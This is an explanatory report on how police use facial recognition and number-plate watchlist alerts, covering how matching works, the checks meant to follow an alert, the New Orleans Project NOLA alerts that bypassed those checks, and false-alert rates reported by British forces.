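# Police Use of Watchlist Alerts: Supervisory Review, Independent Verification, Reporting and Audit

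## What a watchlist alert is and which checks should follow it

A watchlist alert is an automatic message to police officers that a face or number plate passing a camera may match one on a watchlist, the set of faces or plates the system searches for. Officers often call a watchlist of plates a hot list. Cameras on vans, fixed posts or patrol cars supply the images, software compares each one with the list, and an officer receives the result within seconds.

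A watchlist alert suggests who a person might be, but it can be wrong. The software may match two different people, or the list may still include someone whom detectives recently cleared. Even a correct match does not show that the person did what the police suspect. *Facial recognition in policing*, a 2026 statement by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lists wrongful intervention, accusation and arrest among the possible consequences of a false match. Police forces therefore have people check an alert before officers make an arrest.

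### From a face to an alert

The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into three parts. A detector finds the face in a picture, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network then converts the cropped image into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator takes two templates and calculates a similarity score. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs so that pictures of the same person produce similar templates, even when the light or expression differs, and pictures of different people produce very different ones.

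Two templates are "close" when the points they represent are near each other in a space with one dimension for each number in the template. The comparator can measure the straight-line distance between the points, though some products use the angle between them, measured from the origin. For example, if templates had only three numbers, faces at (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) would be √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) ≈ 0.14 apart, while a third face at (0.9, 0.1, 0.7) would be about 1.10 from the first. The developer converts these distances to a scale where a higher number means greater similarity.

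Similarity scores have no standard scale. One developer's runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 19,000, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. The National Academies warn that operators sometimes read scores as probabilities and that this can bias whoever reviews the images. Low scores are ambiguous too, because two pictures of the same person can score as low as pictures of two strangers when the focus is poor.

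The threshold determines whether a score becomes an alert. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the professional guidance for police in England and Wales, defines it as the configurable point at which a comparison results in an alert. If a force sets the threshold at 0.64, a passer-by who scores 0.66 against a watchlist entry triggers an alert, while one who scores 0.62 does not, and the officers never learn how close that comparison came. A higher threshold reduces false alerts, in which the person flagged is not the one on the watchlist, but it also lets more listed people pass unnoticed. The system's owner chooses the setting, often on the supplier's advice, so the number of false alerts depends partly on policy.

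The length of the watchlist also affects the risk of a false match. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot on part of the railway network, gives a typical range of several hundred to a few thousand entries. If 5,000 people walk past a camera linked to a list of 2,000, the system makes the equivalent of ten million comparisons, each of which could wrongly match two strangers. Many systems need a higher threshold as the list grows to keep the rate of false matches level. Facial recognition cannot tell identical twins apart at any practical threshold.

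### Number plates

Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) is simpler. The software converts a photograph of the plate into text and searches the list for that text. In Britain, the Home Office's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) govern its use. They call the text, with its time and place, a "read", and a match with a listed plate a "hit", which is another word for an alert. For a fixed camera, they allow four seconds from read to alarm.

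The same standards require cameras to read 95 per cent of captured plates accurately, so a compliant camera may misread one in twenty. Few of those misreads cause a false alert, because the wrong text must also be on the list. When it is, an officer can find the mistake by comparing the text with a picture of the plate, which systems that police own or control must supply.

A correct read still gives little information about the driver. The College of Policing's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* (2013) reminds investigators that the data show the movements of a vehicle, not a person. The driver may be the suspect's sister or somebody who recently bought the car.

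### Live and retrospective facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* (2022) describes its purpose as locating persons of interest. Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event, when an investigator searches a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, against a database of known faces. The New York City Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), covers only retrospective searches. The department normally searches its own arrest and parole photographs and says it does not use real-time recognition. British forces are also exploring a hybrid, in which an officer photographs someone in the street and checks the face through a mobile app.

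In live use, police already have a reason to look for a particular person, and a match gives that person's possible location. Police run a retrospective search to find out who an offender is, so a mistaken match puts an uninvolved person under suspicion.

A live system reports only matches that score above its threshold, whereas an investigator's search usually has no threshold and returns a fixed number of the most similar photographs, whether or not the right person is in the database. Each person on that list is a candidate, someone the software has proposed but no human has yet confirmed as a match. In an example from the National Academies, a reviewer who wrongly accepts one non-matching face in a hundred and is shown 50 wrong candidates has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, of accepting at least one of them. The operator of a live system usually has only one proposed pair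 to judge.

Evidence about retrospective searches is also relevant to live alerts, because in both cases someone must decide whether two pictures of a stranger show the same person. Psychologists call this task unfamiliar face matching, and people find it harder than they expect. A live operator has minutes at most before the passer-by is gone, whereas an investigator running a retrospective search may have days. According to research summarised by the National Academies, reviewers do better without a time limit, so results from unhurried reviewers probably overstate how well a live operator can do.

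An officer at a live deployment, however, may already be facing the person. The officer can look at the face from another angle, ask for a name and check a document. This can clear up a mistake quickly, but by then police have already stopped the person.

### The chain of checks

There are nine steps between creating the watchlist and the final audit. Each should catch an error that earlier steps can let through.

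| Step | The error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Entry on the watchlist | The police list the wrong person or vehicle, use a poor image, or keep an entry after the reason for it has gone. |
| Alert | A resemblance is too weak to deserve an officer's attention, and the threshold filters it out. |
| Comparison by a person | The software has paired two different people, or misread a plate. |
| Supervisory approval | An officer is about to act without sufficient grounds, or on an entry that no longer justifies action. |
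| Stop | The pictures look alike, but the person's documents, answers or appearance show that he is someone else. |
| Corroboration | The police have the right person in front of them, but he did not commit the offence. |
| Arrest | The evidence, taken together, falls short of what the law requires for taking someone into custody. |
| Record | An officer's later account differs from what he saw and decided at the time. |
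| Audit | The same fault recurs across many alerts, and no single case reveals it. |

The first step matters more than its place in the table suggests, because nobody at the roadside can easily correct a bad list. For face watchlists, the College of Policing's *Watchlist* tells forces to review the list before each deployment and to load it no more than 24 hours beforehand. The *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* require forces to review plate lists at least once every 28 days. They also tell forces to delete inaccurate entries, but if nobody does, a recovered car can keep triggering alerts for weeks.

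Human comparison provides a second opinion and adds information. The software works with images of 112 by 112 pixels, which are too coarse to show small scars or moles, but a person looking at the original pictures can sometimes see them. A mark that appears in one picture but not the other may rule out a match. This advantage disappears when the camera image is blurred.

The order varies. In British Transport Police's published sequence, a senior officer authorises the deployment before the cameras start. After an alert, one operator or one officer on the ground reviews the two images, decides whether to approach the person and records the decision in the software. The sequence includes supervisory approval of the operation as a whole but not of each alert. For retrospective searches, the stop should usually come later than in the table. Under NYPD policy, the facial recognition process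 does not by itself establish a basis for a stop, so the investigator needs to find other evidence first.

The technology does not enforce any of these checks. Officers receive alerts whether or not anyone carries out the checks, as they did for two years in New Orleans.

The final audit may be internal, with the force examining its own records, or external, by a body that does not answer to the police chief, such as a regulator, an inspectorate or a court. Either kind of auditor needs to know what the force's labels mean. The College of Policing calls an alert "false" when the operator judges that the two images show different people, though that judgement may be wrong. It calls an alert a "confirmed false alert" when officers have spoken to the person and established the mistake.

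### One alert, three checks

Supervisory review, independent verification and corroboration are easy to confuse because each involves a second person or information beyond the first picture. A hypothetical alert shows how they differ.

At 5.40 on a Tuesday afternoon, a camera at a railway station captures a man's face in the crowd. The watchlist includes a custody photograph of Adam Reeve, whom detectives suspect of robbing a shop two weeks earlier. The similarity score between the two faces is above the threshold for an alert. The operator looks at the two pictures and thinks they show the same man.

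Supervisory review means approval by a more senior officer, here the operator's sergeant. She reads the entry, checks that detectives still want Reeve and decides whether two officers should approach. She can notice if detectives ruled him out on Monday and nobody updated the list. She is less able to catch a misidentification, because the operator has told her "it's him" before she looks at the screen.

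For independent verification, a second trained reviewer sees only the two pictures, without the score, the name or the operator's opinion. He answers "same", "different" or "cannot tell". If the man in the station is Reeve's younger brother, the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing, since nobody has suggested an answer to him. The reviewer knows nothing about the robbery, so he cannot say whether a stop is justified.

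Suppose the sergeant and the reviewer are both right that the man is Reeve. His walk through a station on Tuesday is not evidence that he committed a robbery two weeks earlier. Corroboration is evidence that links him to the offence and does not derive from the match, such as his fingerprint on the shop's till. If his employer's records and a colleague instead place him at work forty miles away during the robbery, he is the wrong suspect even though he was correctly identified, and further reviews of his face would not have revealed this.

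These distinctions are less clear in real procedures. The NYPD policy requires a visual comparison by a trained investigator, a peer review by other investigators, a supervisor's final approval and then corroborating evidence from the detective on the case. Many live deployments could not complete all these steps in the minutes available. But the peer reviewers receive a candidate whom a colleague has already picked out, so their review is not fully independent verification.

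### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

American law sets two standards for what an officer may do next. The lower standard, reasonable suspicion, permits a brief stop to ask questions. The officer must be able to point to specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in a crime; a hunch is not enough. An arrest or a warrant requires probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed an offence. Neither standard is defined as a percentage, and both require much less proof than a criminal conviction.

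What the officers must establish depends on why Reeve is on the list. If a judge has issued a warrant for his arrest for the robbery, the judge has already found probable cause, and the officers only need to establish that this man is Reeve. Without a warrant, they also need enough facts about the robbery itself. Under the NYPD policy, a possible match alone is not grounds for a stop and does not establish probable cause.

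In England and Wales, an officer ordinarily needs reasonable grounds for suspicion both to search someone in the street and to make an arrest without a warrant, though the arrest must also be necessary. The required level of suspicion therefore does not rise between the search and the arrest the way it does between a stop and an arrest in the United States.

Some watchlist entries give no grounds for suspicion. The College of Policing allows forces to list missing people at increased risk of harm and, by exception, victims and possible witnesses. Even a correct alert for one of them may give an officer no reason to arrest anyone, so the officer who receives it needs to see why the person is listed as well as who they are.

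## New Orleans: two years of alerts without the required checks

From early 2023 until April 2025, police officers in New Orleans received live facial recognition alerts on their phones from a private camera network. Throughout that time, city rules limited facial recognition to certain violent crimes and required regular reports to the City Council, and police leaders had promised that a supervisor would approve each search. But the rules dealt with searches that a detective requested, and the alerts arrived without a request. An officer with the alert app could learn a suspect's name and location before anyone else in the department had approved, checked or recorded anything.

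### The 2020 ban and the 2022 rules

New Orleans officials denied for years that their police used facial recognition, although detectives had access to it through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. The Lens, a local news site, exposed the practice in 2020. Its article *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* describes emails in which detectives asked the state to identify people. Shaun Ferguson, then police superintendent, told the council that he had not known about this access and that his department had no policy on it.

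In December 2020, a month after the exposure, the council voted six to one to ban facial recognition. The ordinance prohibited city officials from using the technology or any information derived from it, but police could still use evidence from facial recognition if it was not generated "by, with the knowledge of, or at the request of the City". Eugene Green, a council member, later described this as information that somebody had dropped into an investigator's lap. The exception became important once a private network began producing its own matches.

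An early draft of the ban also included approval procedures and regular reports for the city's whole surveillance system. The council removed these before the vote, leaving a requirement that each department using surveillance technology appoint a data protection officer.

By July 2022 killings had reached levels last seen in the mid-2000s, and the council voted 4–2 to let police use facial recognition again. The ordinance lists 39 crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022), including shootings, carjackings and rapes (Governing, *New Orleans City Council Regulates Facial Recognition*, republished from the Times-Picayune). The police had no software of their own and had to send each request to the state's fusion centre, an office at State Police headquarters where several law enforcement agencies share data.

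Two weeks later, a second ordinance added reporting requirements. According to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, the police had to tell the chair of the council's Criminal Justice Committee every quarter how often they had requested a search, how often a search produced a match, whom they suspected and whether they made an arrest. After a year, the department had to review in detail how well its surveillance technologies worked.

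Several council members also wanted a judge to approve every search. Their first attempt failed on a tied vote in July, when the council's president, Helena Moreno, was at home with Covid. Moreno co-sponsored a second attempt, but the sponsors dropped the requirement hours before the August vote because the criminal court judges said they did not understand the technology well enough. That left approval to the police department. Green said internal policy would require a supervisor's consent, and the New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022), called for a lieutenant's written approval and peer review of any possible match.

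It is unclear whether the council itself ever required a second reviewer. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*, a trade-press report from 2025, says the 2022 ordinance mandated dual review. But in the newspaper's August 2022 report, both Green and a critic of the law describe procedures that the police would write for themselves. The difference matters to anyone drafting similar rules, because a police chief can change an internal policy without a vote.

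In July 2022, the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana complained that nothing in the ordinance or the police guidelines ensured that the public would find out about violations. The alerts started in early 2023.

### Project NOLA and its watchlist

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. Homeowners, businesses and churches host its cameras and pay a fee to connect them. WBHM's public radio report *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* puts the number of cameras at more than 5,000 by late 2025. Lagarde added live facial recognition in 2022, and about 200 of the cameras can now run it, most of them in the French Quarter and the nearby business districts.

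The city had no contract with Project NOLA. Individual officers downloaded its app and signed up for alerts, Lagarde told Axios (*New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial*). When a camera picked up a face that resembled one on the watchlist, the app sent the officer the possible match's name and current location, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

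Lagarde and one other supervisor put people on the list. In Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, he says they add someone when the authorities issue a public alert for a person wanted for a felony, the more serious class of crime in American law. He described a stricter standard in a television interview republished by the radio station ALT 92.3, saying the network scans only for people with felony warrants.

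WBHM describes a broader list, with about 250 people on it in December 2025. Federal, state or local agencies wanted some of them, but Lagarde was tracking others on his own initiative because they seemed to be involved in serious crime. While the reporter was in the office, a computer voice announced a match with the "Tier Two Hot List". Lagarde said this meant someone who was involved in gang activity and had recently been seen on camera with a gun. An officer who receives an alert for such a person may be relying on a private citizen's opinion of video footage rather than a warrant.

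Sources also disagree about the size of the list. The ACLU (2025) put it at tens of thousands of faces taken from police mugshot databases. The two figures may refer to different things, such as a short list of current targets and a larger store of photographs, or the list may have shrunk between May and December. A list of 25,000 entries instead of 250 would mean a hundred times as many comparisons, each with some chance of a false match.

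Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. Louisiana's public records laws do not cover Project NOLA's footage, and Biometric Update's *Project NOLA’s facial recognition push raises legal and civil rights questions* found no published audit of how the organisation compiles its lists or verifies matches before sending them out.

### What each alert skipped

The table sets a lawful search beside an alert. The second column combines the two ordinances of 2022 with the department's draft policy.

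| Step | Search under the 2022 rules | Project NOLA alert | What the alert skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the person | A detective has a picture of an unknown suspect in one of the listed crimes. | Lagarde or a colleague adds a name and photograph to the watchlist. | A police decision that the crime qualifies and the entry is up to date |
| Approval | A lieutenant approves the request in writing. | The officer has already signed up, and the alert arrives by phone. | Supervisory review |
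| Search | The fusion centre compares one picture with state databases. | Cameras compare every passing face with the watchlist. | The limit to one investigation |
| Comparing the faces | A trained investigator compares the pictures and colleagues review the result. | No police reviewer has to look before the alert reaches officers. | A second opinion on the match |
| Acting on the match | The match is only a lead, and an arrest needs other evidence. | The officer can go straight to the location. | Any prompt to look for corroboration |
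| Recording | The detective puts the request and the result in the case file. | The department reportedly keeps no record of alerts. | A trail for supervisors, courts and auditors |
| Reporting | The council receives figures every quarter. | The council receives nothing. | Outside oversight |

These omissions were more serious in some cases than in others. When a person was wanted on a judge's warrant, only their identity was in doubt, so the main danger was the failure to compare faces. If Lagarde had listed the person on his own initiative, the officer also needed evidence of a crime, and the alert supplied none that a court or a detective had tested.

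No rule attached to the app required officers to compare the photographs or confirm the warrant before making an arrest, and a supervisor would have had no record of whether they had. Officers may well have done some checking of their own, since eWeek describes how they could research the person, go to the location and make an arrest.

The lawful route was slow, and police seldom used it. A federal audit in 2023 found 19 logged requests and one confirmed match. The state system also worked only retrospectively, so it could not tell an officer that a known fugitive had just walked down Bourbon Street. The department's draft policy anticipated using facial recognition to find someone with an arrest warrant, again with a lieutenant's written approval, so the police had already worked out what a supervised version of such alerts might require.

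### At least 34 arrests

Police made at least 34 arrests after Project NOLA alerts. Biometric Update reports that none appeared in the quarterly filings to the council. According to eWeek, the number comes from a claim on Facebook by Project NOLA, which had an interest in showing that its cameras worked.

Other reports give figures that are hard to reconcile with this one. A second report from Biometric Update says the network had already contributed to 34 arrests by 2023. The television report on ALT 92.3 attributes at least 43 arrests to the technology in 2025 alone. That count may include arrests by the State Police and federal agencies, which continued to receive alerts after the city's officers stopped. It is safest to treat 34 as a minimum that nobody outside Project NOLA has confirmed.

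The offences are uncertain too. Biometric Update says they ranged from felony warrants to minor offences. If so, the 2022 ordinance would not have allowed even a supervised search in some of the cases that led to arrests.

The police department told the council that it had no records of its use of the alerts. Yet screenshots shared by local journalists show officers receiving alerts as late as 2024, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. The ACLU adds that officers rarely mentioned the alerts in their investigative reports. This can harm a defendant because, if an officer reports only that he recognised a wanted man in the street, the defence lawyer does not know that software identified the man and has no reason to ask how good the match was.

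The most important missing number is the count of false alerts. Calculating precision, the share of alerts that are correct, requires that count and the total number of alerts, and neither can be worked out from the number of arrests. If officers made 34 arrests from 40 alerts, the system was very accurate, but if they received 4,000 alerts, nearly all of them led to no arrest, and someone would need to find out why.

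Even a complete log would need careful reading, because many of the hits could be repeats. Lagarde says the system produces hundreds of hits on a busy day. When he put his own face on the list and walked around the French Quarter with a television reporter, the cameras flagged him 74 times in 90 minutes. This suggests that the cameras are good at finding a listed person who is there, but it doesn't show how often they wrongly flag people who aren't on the list.

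Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told Biometric Update that no public logs show how often matches were wrong or led to mistaken arrests. The press reports and the ACLU's statement do not name anyone whom police wrongly arrested because of a Project NOLA alert, but this is weak evidence that no such arrest happened. Someone whom officers stopped for five minutes and released would probably not have known that a camera was the reason.

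### The pause in April 2025

Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the alerts in April 2025. The Washington Post published its investigation of them on 19 May. Some accounts reverse this order. ASIS International writes that the suspension came soon after the investigation, and Biometric Update describes Kirkpatrick's April decision as a response to the article.

The Post may still have prompted the decision. Axios reported in May that the department had paused the alerts amid legal and privacy questions from the newspaper, which would mean that the reporters made their enquiries before the pause and published their article after it. Kirkpatrick, however, told public radio that she had concluded in April that working with Project NOLA might violate the ordinance, and told the television station that she acted after discovering that some officers had downloaded the app. According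 to a police statement in the AI Incident Database's *Project NOLA says NOPD opted out of automatic alerts* (2025), she suspended the alerts once she was made aware of them.

Biometric Update offers a third explanation, an internal audit that followed citizen complaints and media coverage. Its unnamed sources say the city's Independent Police Monitor, a civilian oversight office, had also raised concerns. Lagarde maintains that the monitor, the district attorney and police leaders all looked at the system and found nothing wrong.

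These explanations could overlap, since a reporter's questions might have led to an audit that uncovered the app. Whichever is correct, the practice had gone on for about two years before the chief intervened. Kirkpatrick said she had been unaware of it, as Ferguson had said in 2020 that he was unaware of his detectives' requests to the state. Neither chief had a routine report that would have revealed what officers were doing.

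Whether the alerts broke the law depends partly on the exception from 2020. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, argues that police are allowed to use facial recognition that they did not request or control, so "technically, no law was broken". The ACLU disagrees, saying that the council kept its ban on facial recognition as a surveillance tool when it relaxed the other rules in 2022. Kirkpatrick held that the ordinance allowed still images but did not clearly authorise live feeds.

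Goyeneche's argument looks weak under the 2020 wording. The exception excluded anything generated with the city's knowledge or at its request. The exception could cover an unexpected phone call from a shopkeeper whose camera had recognised a fugitive, but an officer who installs an app and subscribes to its alerts knows they are coming and has, in effect, asked for them.

Kirkpatrick promised a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, what arrests they had made and whether they had violated the ordinance. According to eWeek, the review would also establish how often the matches were wrong. Neither Axios in September 2025 nor public radio in December reported any findings, and there is no sign of a published result in later coverage. The department said it had no relevant files of its own, so investigators would have needed the officers' phones or Project NOLA's logs to determine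 how often the matches were wrong.

In *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (The Lens, September 2026), Bruce Reilly, deputy director of the advocacy group Voice of the Experienced, wrote that the police had violated the city's ban and that nobody had been held accountable.

### The jail escape and the arguments over alerts

Supporters of the alerts cite above all the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail on 16 May 2025. Project NOLA says the State Police sent it the escapees' details at 10.35 that morning and its cameras found two of them in the French Quarter less than ten minutes later. State officers arrested one near a hotel. The other left the area the cameras covered and was still free three days later. Kirkpatrick said, "This is the exact reason why facial recognition technology is so critical."

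She had already stopped automatic alerts to city officers, and that day's alerts went to the State Police. The success shows what the technology can do when officers respond at once, but the conditions were nearly ideal. The authorities knew exactly who had escaped, had recent photographs of them and needed no further evidence to detain them. A supervisor could have approved all ten entries together before the search began, so the case does not support skipping approval. Lagarde blamed a different delay, saying police would have caught both men if the authorities had released the escapees' information sooner.

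He also says that police have missed suspects because of the pause. In his example, the cameras detected a woman wanted for sex trafficking seven times before police arrested her without an alert. Kirkpatrick complained to the council of a double standard, since state and federal officers in the same streets could still receive alerts. She compared an alert to a 911 call from a citizen who has seen a wanted man. Both give police a tip that they still have to verify, but a dispatcher can ask the caller what he saw and how sure he is, and the call normally leaves a record.

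In the interview on ALT 92.3, Kirkpatrick proposed changing the old arrangement rather than restoring it. She wanted to restrict alerts to felonies and court-ordered cases, build accuracy thresholds into the software and delete data unconnected with a case after 30 days. After an alert, officers could "freeze the scene" and gather evidence, but they could not detain someone based on the alert alone. It is hard to see how officers could freeze a scene without stopping the person who triggered the alert, and a workable rule would need to specify how.

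The ACLU's main objection is that mistakes will put innocent people in custody. It cites Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia who spent six days in jail in late 2022 because of a false match with a suspect in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. His arrest followed a search of a still image, and it shows that a slower search, with more time for checks, can also end in a wrongful arrest. It is not evidence about Project NOLA's accuracy. The ACLU argues that live alerts multiply the danger. They do increase the number of comparisons, but an officer who meets the person face to face may notice the error. New Orleans has published no figures to show which effect is larger.

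Other objections would remain even if every match were correct. The ACLU fears that immigrants and activists could end up on the watchlist without anyone knowing, and it says that Project NOLA can search 30 days of stored video to retrace a person's movements. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that police could avoid constitutional limits on surveillance by leaving it to private individuals. Lagarde replies that his system is more accountable than a government one because any host who loses trust in it can unplug the camera. That option is available to hosts, but not to a passer-by whom the software has mistaken for someone else.

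### The 2025 proposal and the position in late 2026

After the Post's article, council members Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green proposed to make live facial recognition legal. Their ordinance would have let the police run their own system or work with a private one to find violent felony suspects, people who had violated protective orders, missing people and anyone who posed an imminent threat. An outside provider such as Project NOLA would have had to sign a contract with the city or lose its access.

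The proposal would have restored several of the missing checks. A supervisor would have had to approve every use, and police could not have made an arrest on a match alone. The quarterly reports would have named the officer, the software and the source of the database, and given the suspect's race, gender and age. They would also have covered the volume of scans, the watchlists, the matches and the system's accuracy. Nobody can supply that information for 2023 to 2025. The published summaries do not mention any requirement for a second person to compare the faces before officers act.

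Opponents thought it perverse to give police more power after a violation. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that police who had sidestepped modest limits should be put back under the full ban of 2020. Immigration enforcement was another worry. The city said it would not lend the system to federal immigration agents, but French (2025) pointed out in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* that state law requires local officials to assist them.

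The council postponed the matter several times, and Thomas withdrew the ordinance in August 2025. He was running for mayor, and a campaign spokesperson told Axios that the proposal needed more study, including a review of a new state law on immigration enforcement. The idea of a city-run network also stalled. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told public radio that no city ordinance could protect residents if the state or federal government took over such a system. She said the city had "defaulted to a private model".

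In December 2025 Kirkpatrick was still refusing to let officers receive real-time alerts until the law was clear. But Lagarde told WBHM that Project NOLA keeps track of whom the city's police are looking for and sends the department "unsolicited" tips when a camera spots one of those people. These tips reach the police without an app, but they can come from the same cameras, privately compiled list and software as the alerts. If the department does not log the tips, it will be no better able to count mistakes than it was before the pause.

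The alerts to city officers appear to have remained off in 2026. In *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance*, a 2026 interview with a local campaigner, Vogel describes the council and the police as still pushing for the technology, which suggests that they have not yet obtained the legal authority they wanted. Project NOLA's cameras were still in place in August, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The police had announced plans in March to send drones to incidents ahead of officers, and Reilly says that the department now logs hardly any information about nearly all of its drone flights. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*, reported that the city turned down money in September from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing.

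## How often an alert is wrong

A facial recognition system that makes one mistake in ten million comparisons can still be wrong in more than a third of its alerts. It makes millions of comparisons, but very few of the people passing are on the watchlist, so false alerts can be about as common as correct ones.

### Estimating the number of false alerts

Two formulas give a first estimate:

false alerts ≈ faces scanned × watchlist size × false-match rate per comparison

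precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

The false-match rate is the chance that the software scores two different people above the threshold.

In an invented example, 100,000 people walk past a camera linked to a watchlist of 1,000. Twenty of them are on the list, and the system detects 90 per cent of those, giving 18 correct alerts. It also makes 100 million comparisons (100,000 × 1,000). At a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million, about 10 of these produce a false alert. Of the 28 alerts officers receive, 64 per cent are correct, a measure known as precision.

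If the police lengthen the list to 10,000 and nothing else changes, the system sends 100 false alerts and the same 18 correct ones, and precision drops to 15 per cent. An officer who receives an alert should then expect it to be wrong, even though the software is as good as before.

The assumption that nothing else changes is a strong one. If the 9,000 extra people were as likely to walk past as the first 1,000, the camera would capture 200 listed people, the system would send 180 correct alerts, and precision would stay at 64 per cent. Precision falls when police add people who are unlikely to be in the area. The approximation also treats every comparison as equally likely to cause a false alert, although a passer-by with a brother on the list is far more likely to cause one. It works only if the chance of a false alert per face is small. The result is an average, so a day with ten expected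 false alerts could easily have six or fifteen.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, uses the same proportional rule in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which covers the software that Essex Police use. The evaluation gives a false-alert rate of 1 in 5,700 passers-by with a list of 18,000, and 1 in 57,000 with a list of 1,800. NPL ran its test with about 180,000 images and used the rule to scale the results down, so these two figures don't confirm the rule. They imply a false-match rate of roughly 1 in 100 million comparisons, a tenth of the rate in the invented example. At that rate, 100,000 passers-by and a list of 18,000 would still produce 17 or 18 false alerts.

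### What the Metropolitan Police and Essex Police report

The Metropolitan Police's latest published annual results cover September 2024 to September 2025. Cameras scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged ten people, a rate of 0.0003 per cent, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten were black. The force had not published a 2026 edition when Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* appeared in November 2026.

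The force's announcement does not give the total number of alerts, but it reports 962 arrests from live facial recognition. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, those alerts and the 10 false ones add up to at least 972, so about 1 per cent of alerts or fewer were false.

Essex Police claimed one false match in 383,356 "match attempts", which produced 61 alerts over 38 deployments between October 2023 and February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). A University of Cambridge study of more than 40 deployments covers an overlapping period, starting in August 2024, but counts about 1.3 million faces. The BBC's *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software* reports that the study found 123 interventions, 48 arrests and one confirmed mistaken intervention.

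These accounts are hard to reconcile. Officers are unlikely to have intervened 123 times on 61 alerts, unless a few extra deployments in February produced as many alerts as all the earlier ones together. The apparent accuracy also depends on the denominator. One mistake in 383,356 is 2.6 per million, while one in 1.3 million is 0.8 per million.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

Police forces usually publish the error rate per face. Essex Police define the false alert rate as the number of unlisted people who set off an alert, divided by the number of people who pass through the area the camera covers. Nearly all of those people set off no alert, and each of them lowers the rate. An officer deciding whether to approach someone needs a different figure, the share of alerts that are false.

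A system can wrongly flag very few of the people it scans and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Between February and July 2026, a British Transport Police trial scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations and produced one alert, which was wrong, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The Verge's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week* reports that the software used at Oxford Circus in 2020 flagged eight of those 8,600 people, only one of whom the police wanted.

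| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 814 | 88% |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | At least 972, inferred from arrests | 10 | About 3 | About 1% or less |
| Essex Police, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.6% |
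| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | More than 500,000 | 1 | 1 | Less than 2 | 100% |

The railway trial has the lowest rate of false alerts per face in the table. At the Metropolitan Police's annual rate, half a million faces would produce one or two false alerts, so the trial's result was about what should have been expected. Unlike the Metropolitan Police's deployments, the trial found nobody on the watchlist.

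National guidance from the College of Policing also measures false alerts per face, and suggests keeping them below 1 in 1,000 passers-by in most operations. The Oxford Circus deployment scanned 8,600 faces and would have met that standard, although seven of its eight alerts were wrong. A force that scanned three million faces could produce almost 3,000 false alerts and still meet it.

### What happens when nobody records the outcome

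A force counts an alert as false only after an operator or an officer on the ground decides that it is false. If the operator wrongly accepts a match and the passer-by disappears into the crowd, the force may never learn of the error, and both the per-face and per-alert rates will then look too low. An operator can also reject a correct match, and the rates will look too high if the force counts it as a false alert.

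More recent figures from Essex show how much alerts without an intervention could affect precision. After the force resumed live facial recognition in April 2026, it scanned about 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) adds that there were 173 alerts and 143 interventions, which leaves 30 alerts without an intervention. Operators may have had good reasons not to intervene, and nothing suggests that those matches were wrong. But if all 30 had been wrong, precision would have been 83 per cent instead of 100.

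The count of faces is also uncertain, because someone who walks past twice may count as two faces. The New Orleans police had no count of alerts. British police make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, yet inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much these contributed to investigations, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office audited five forces and then recommended comprehensive logs and regular accuracy checks.

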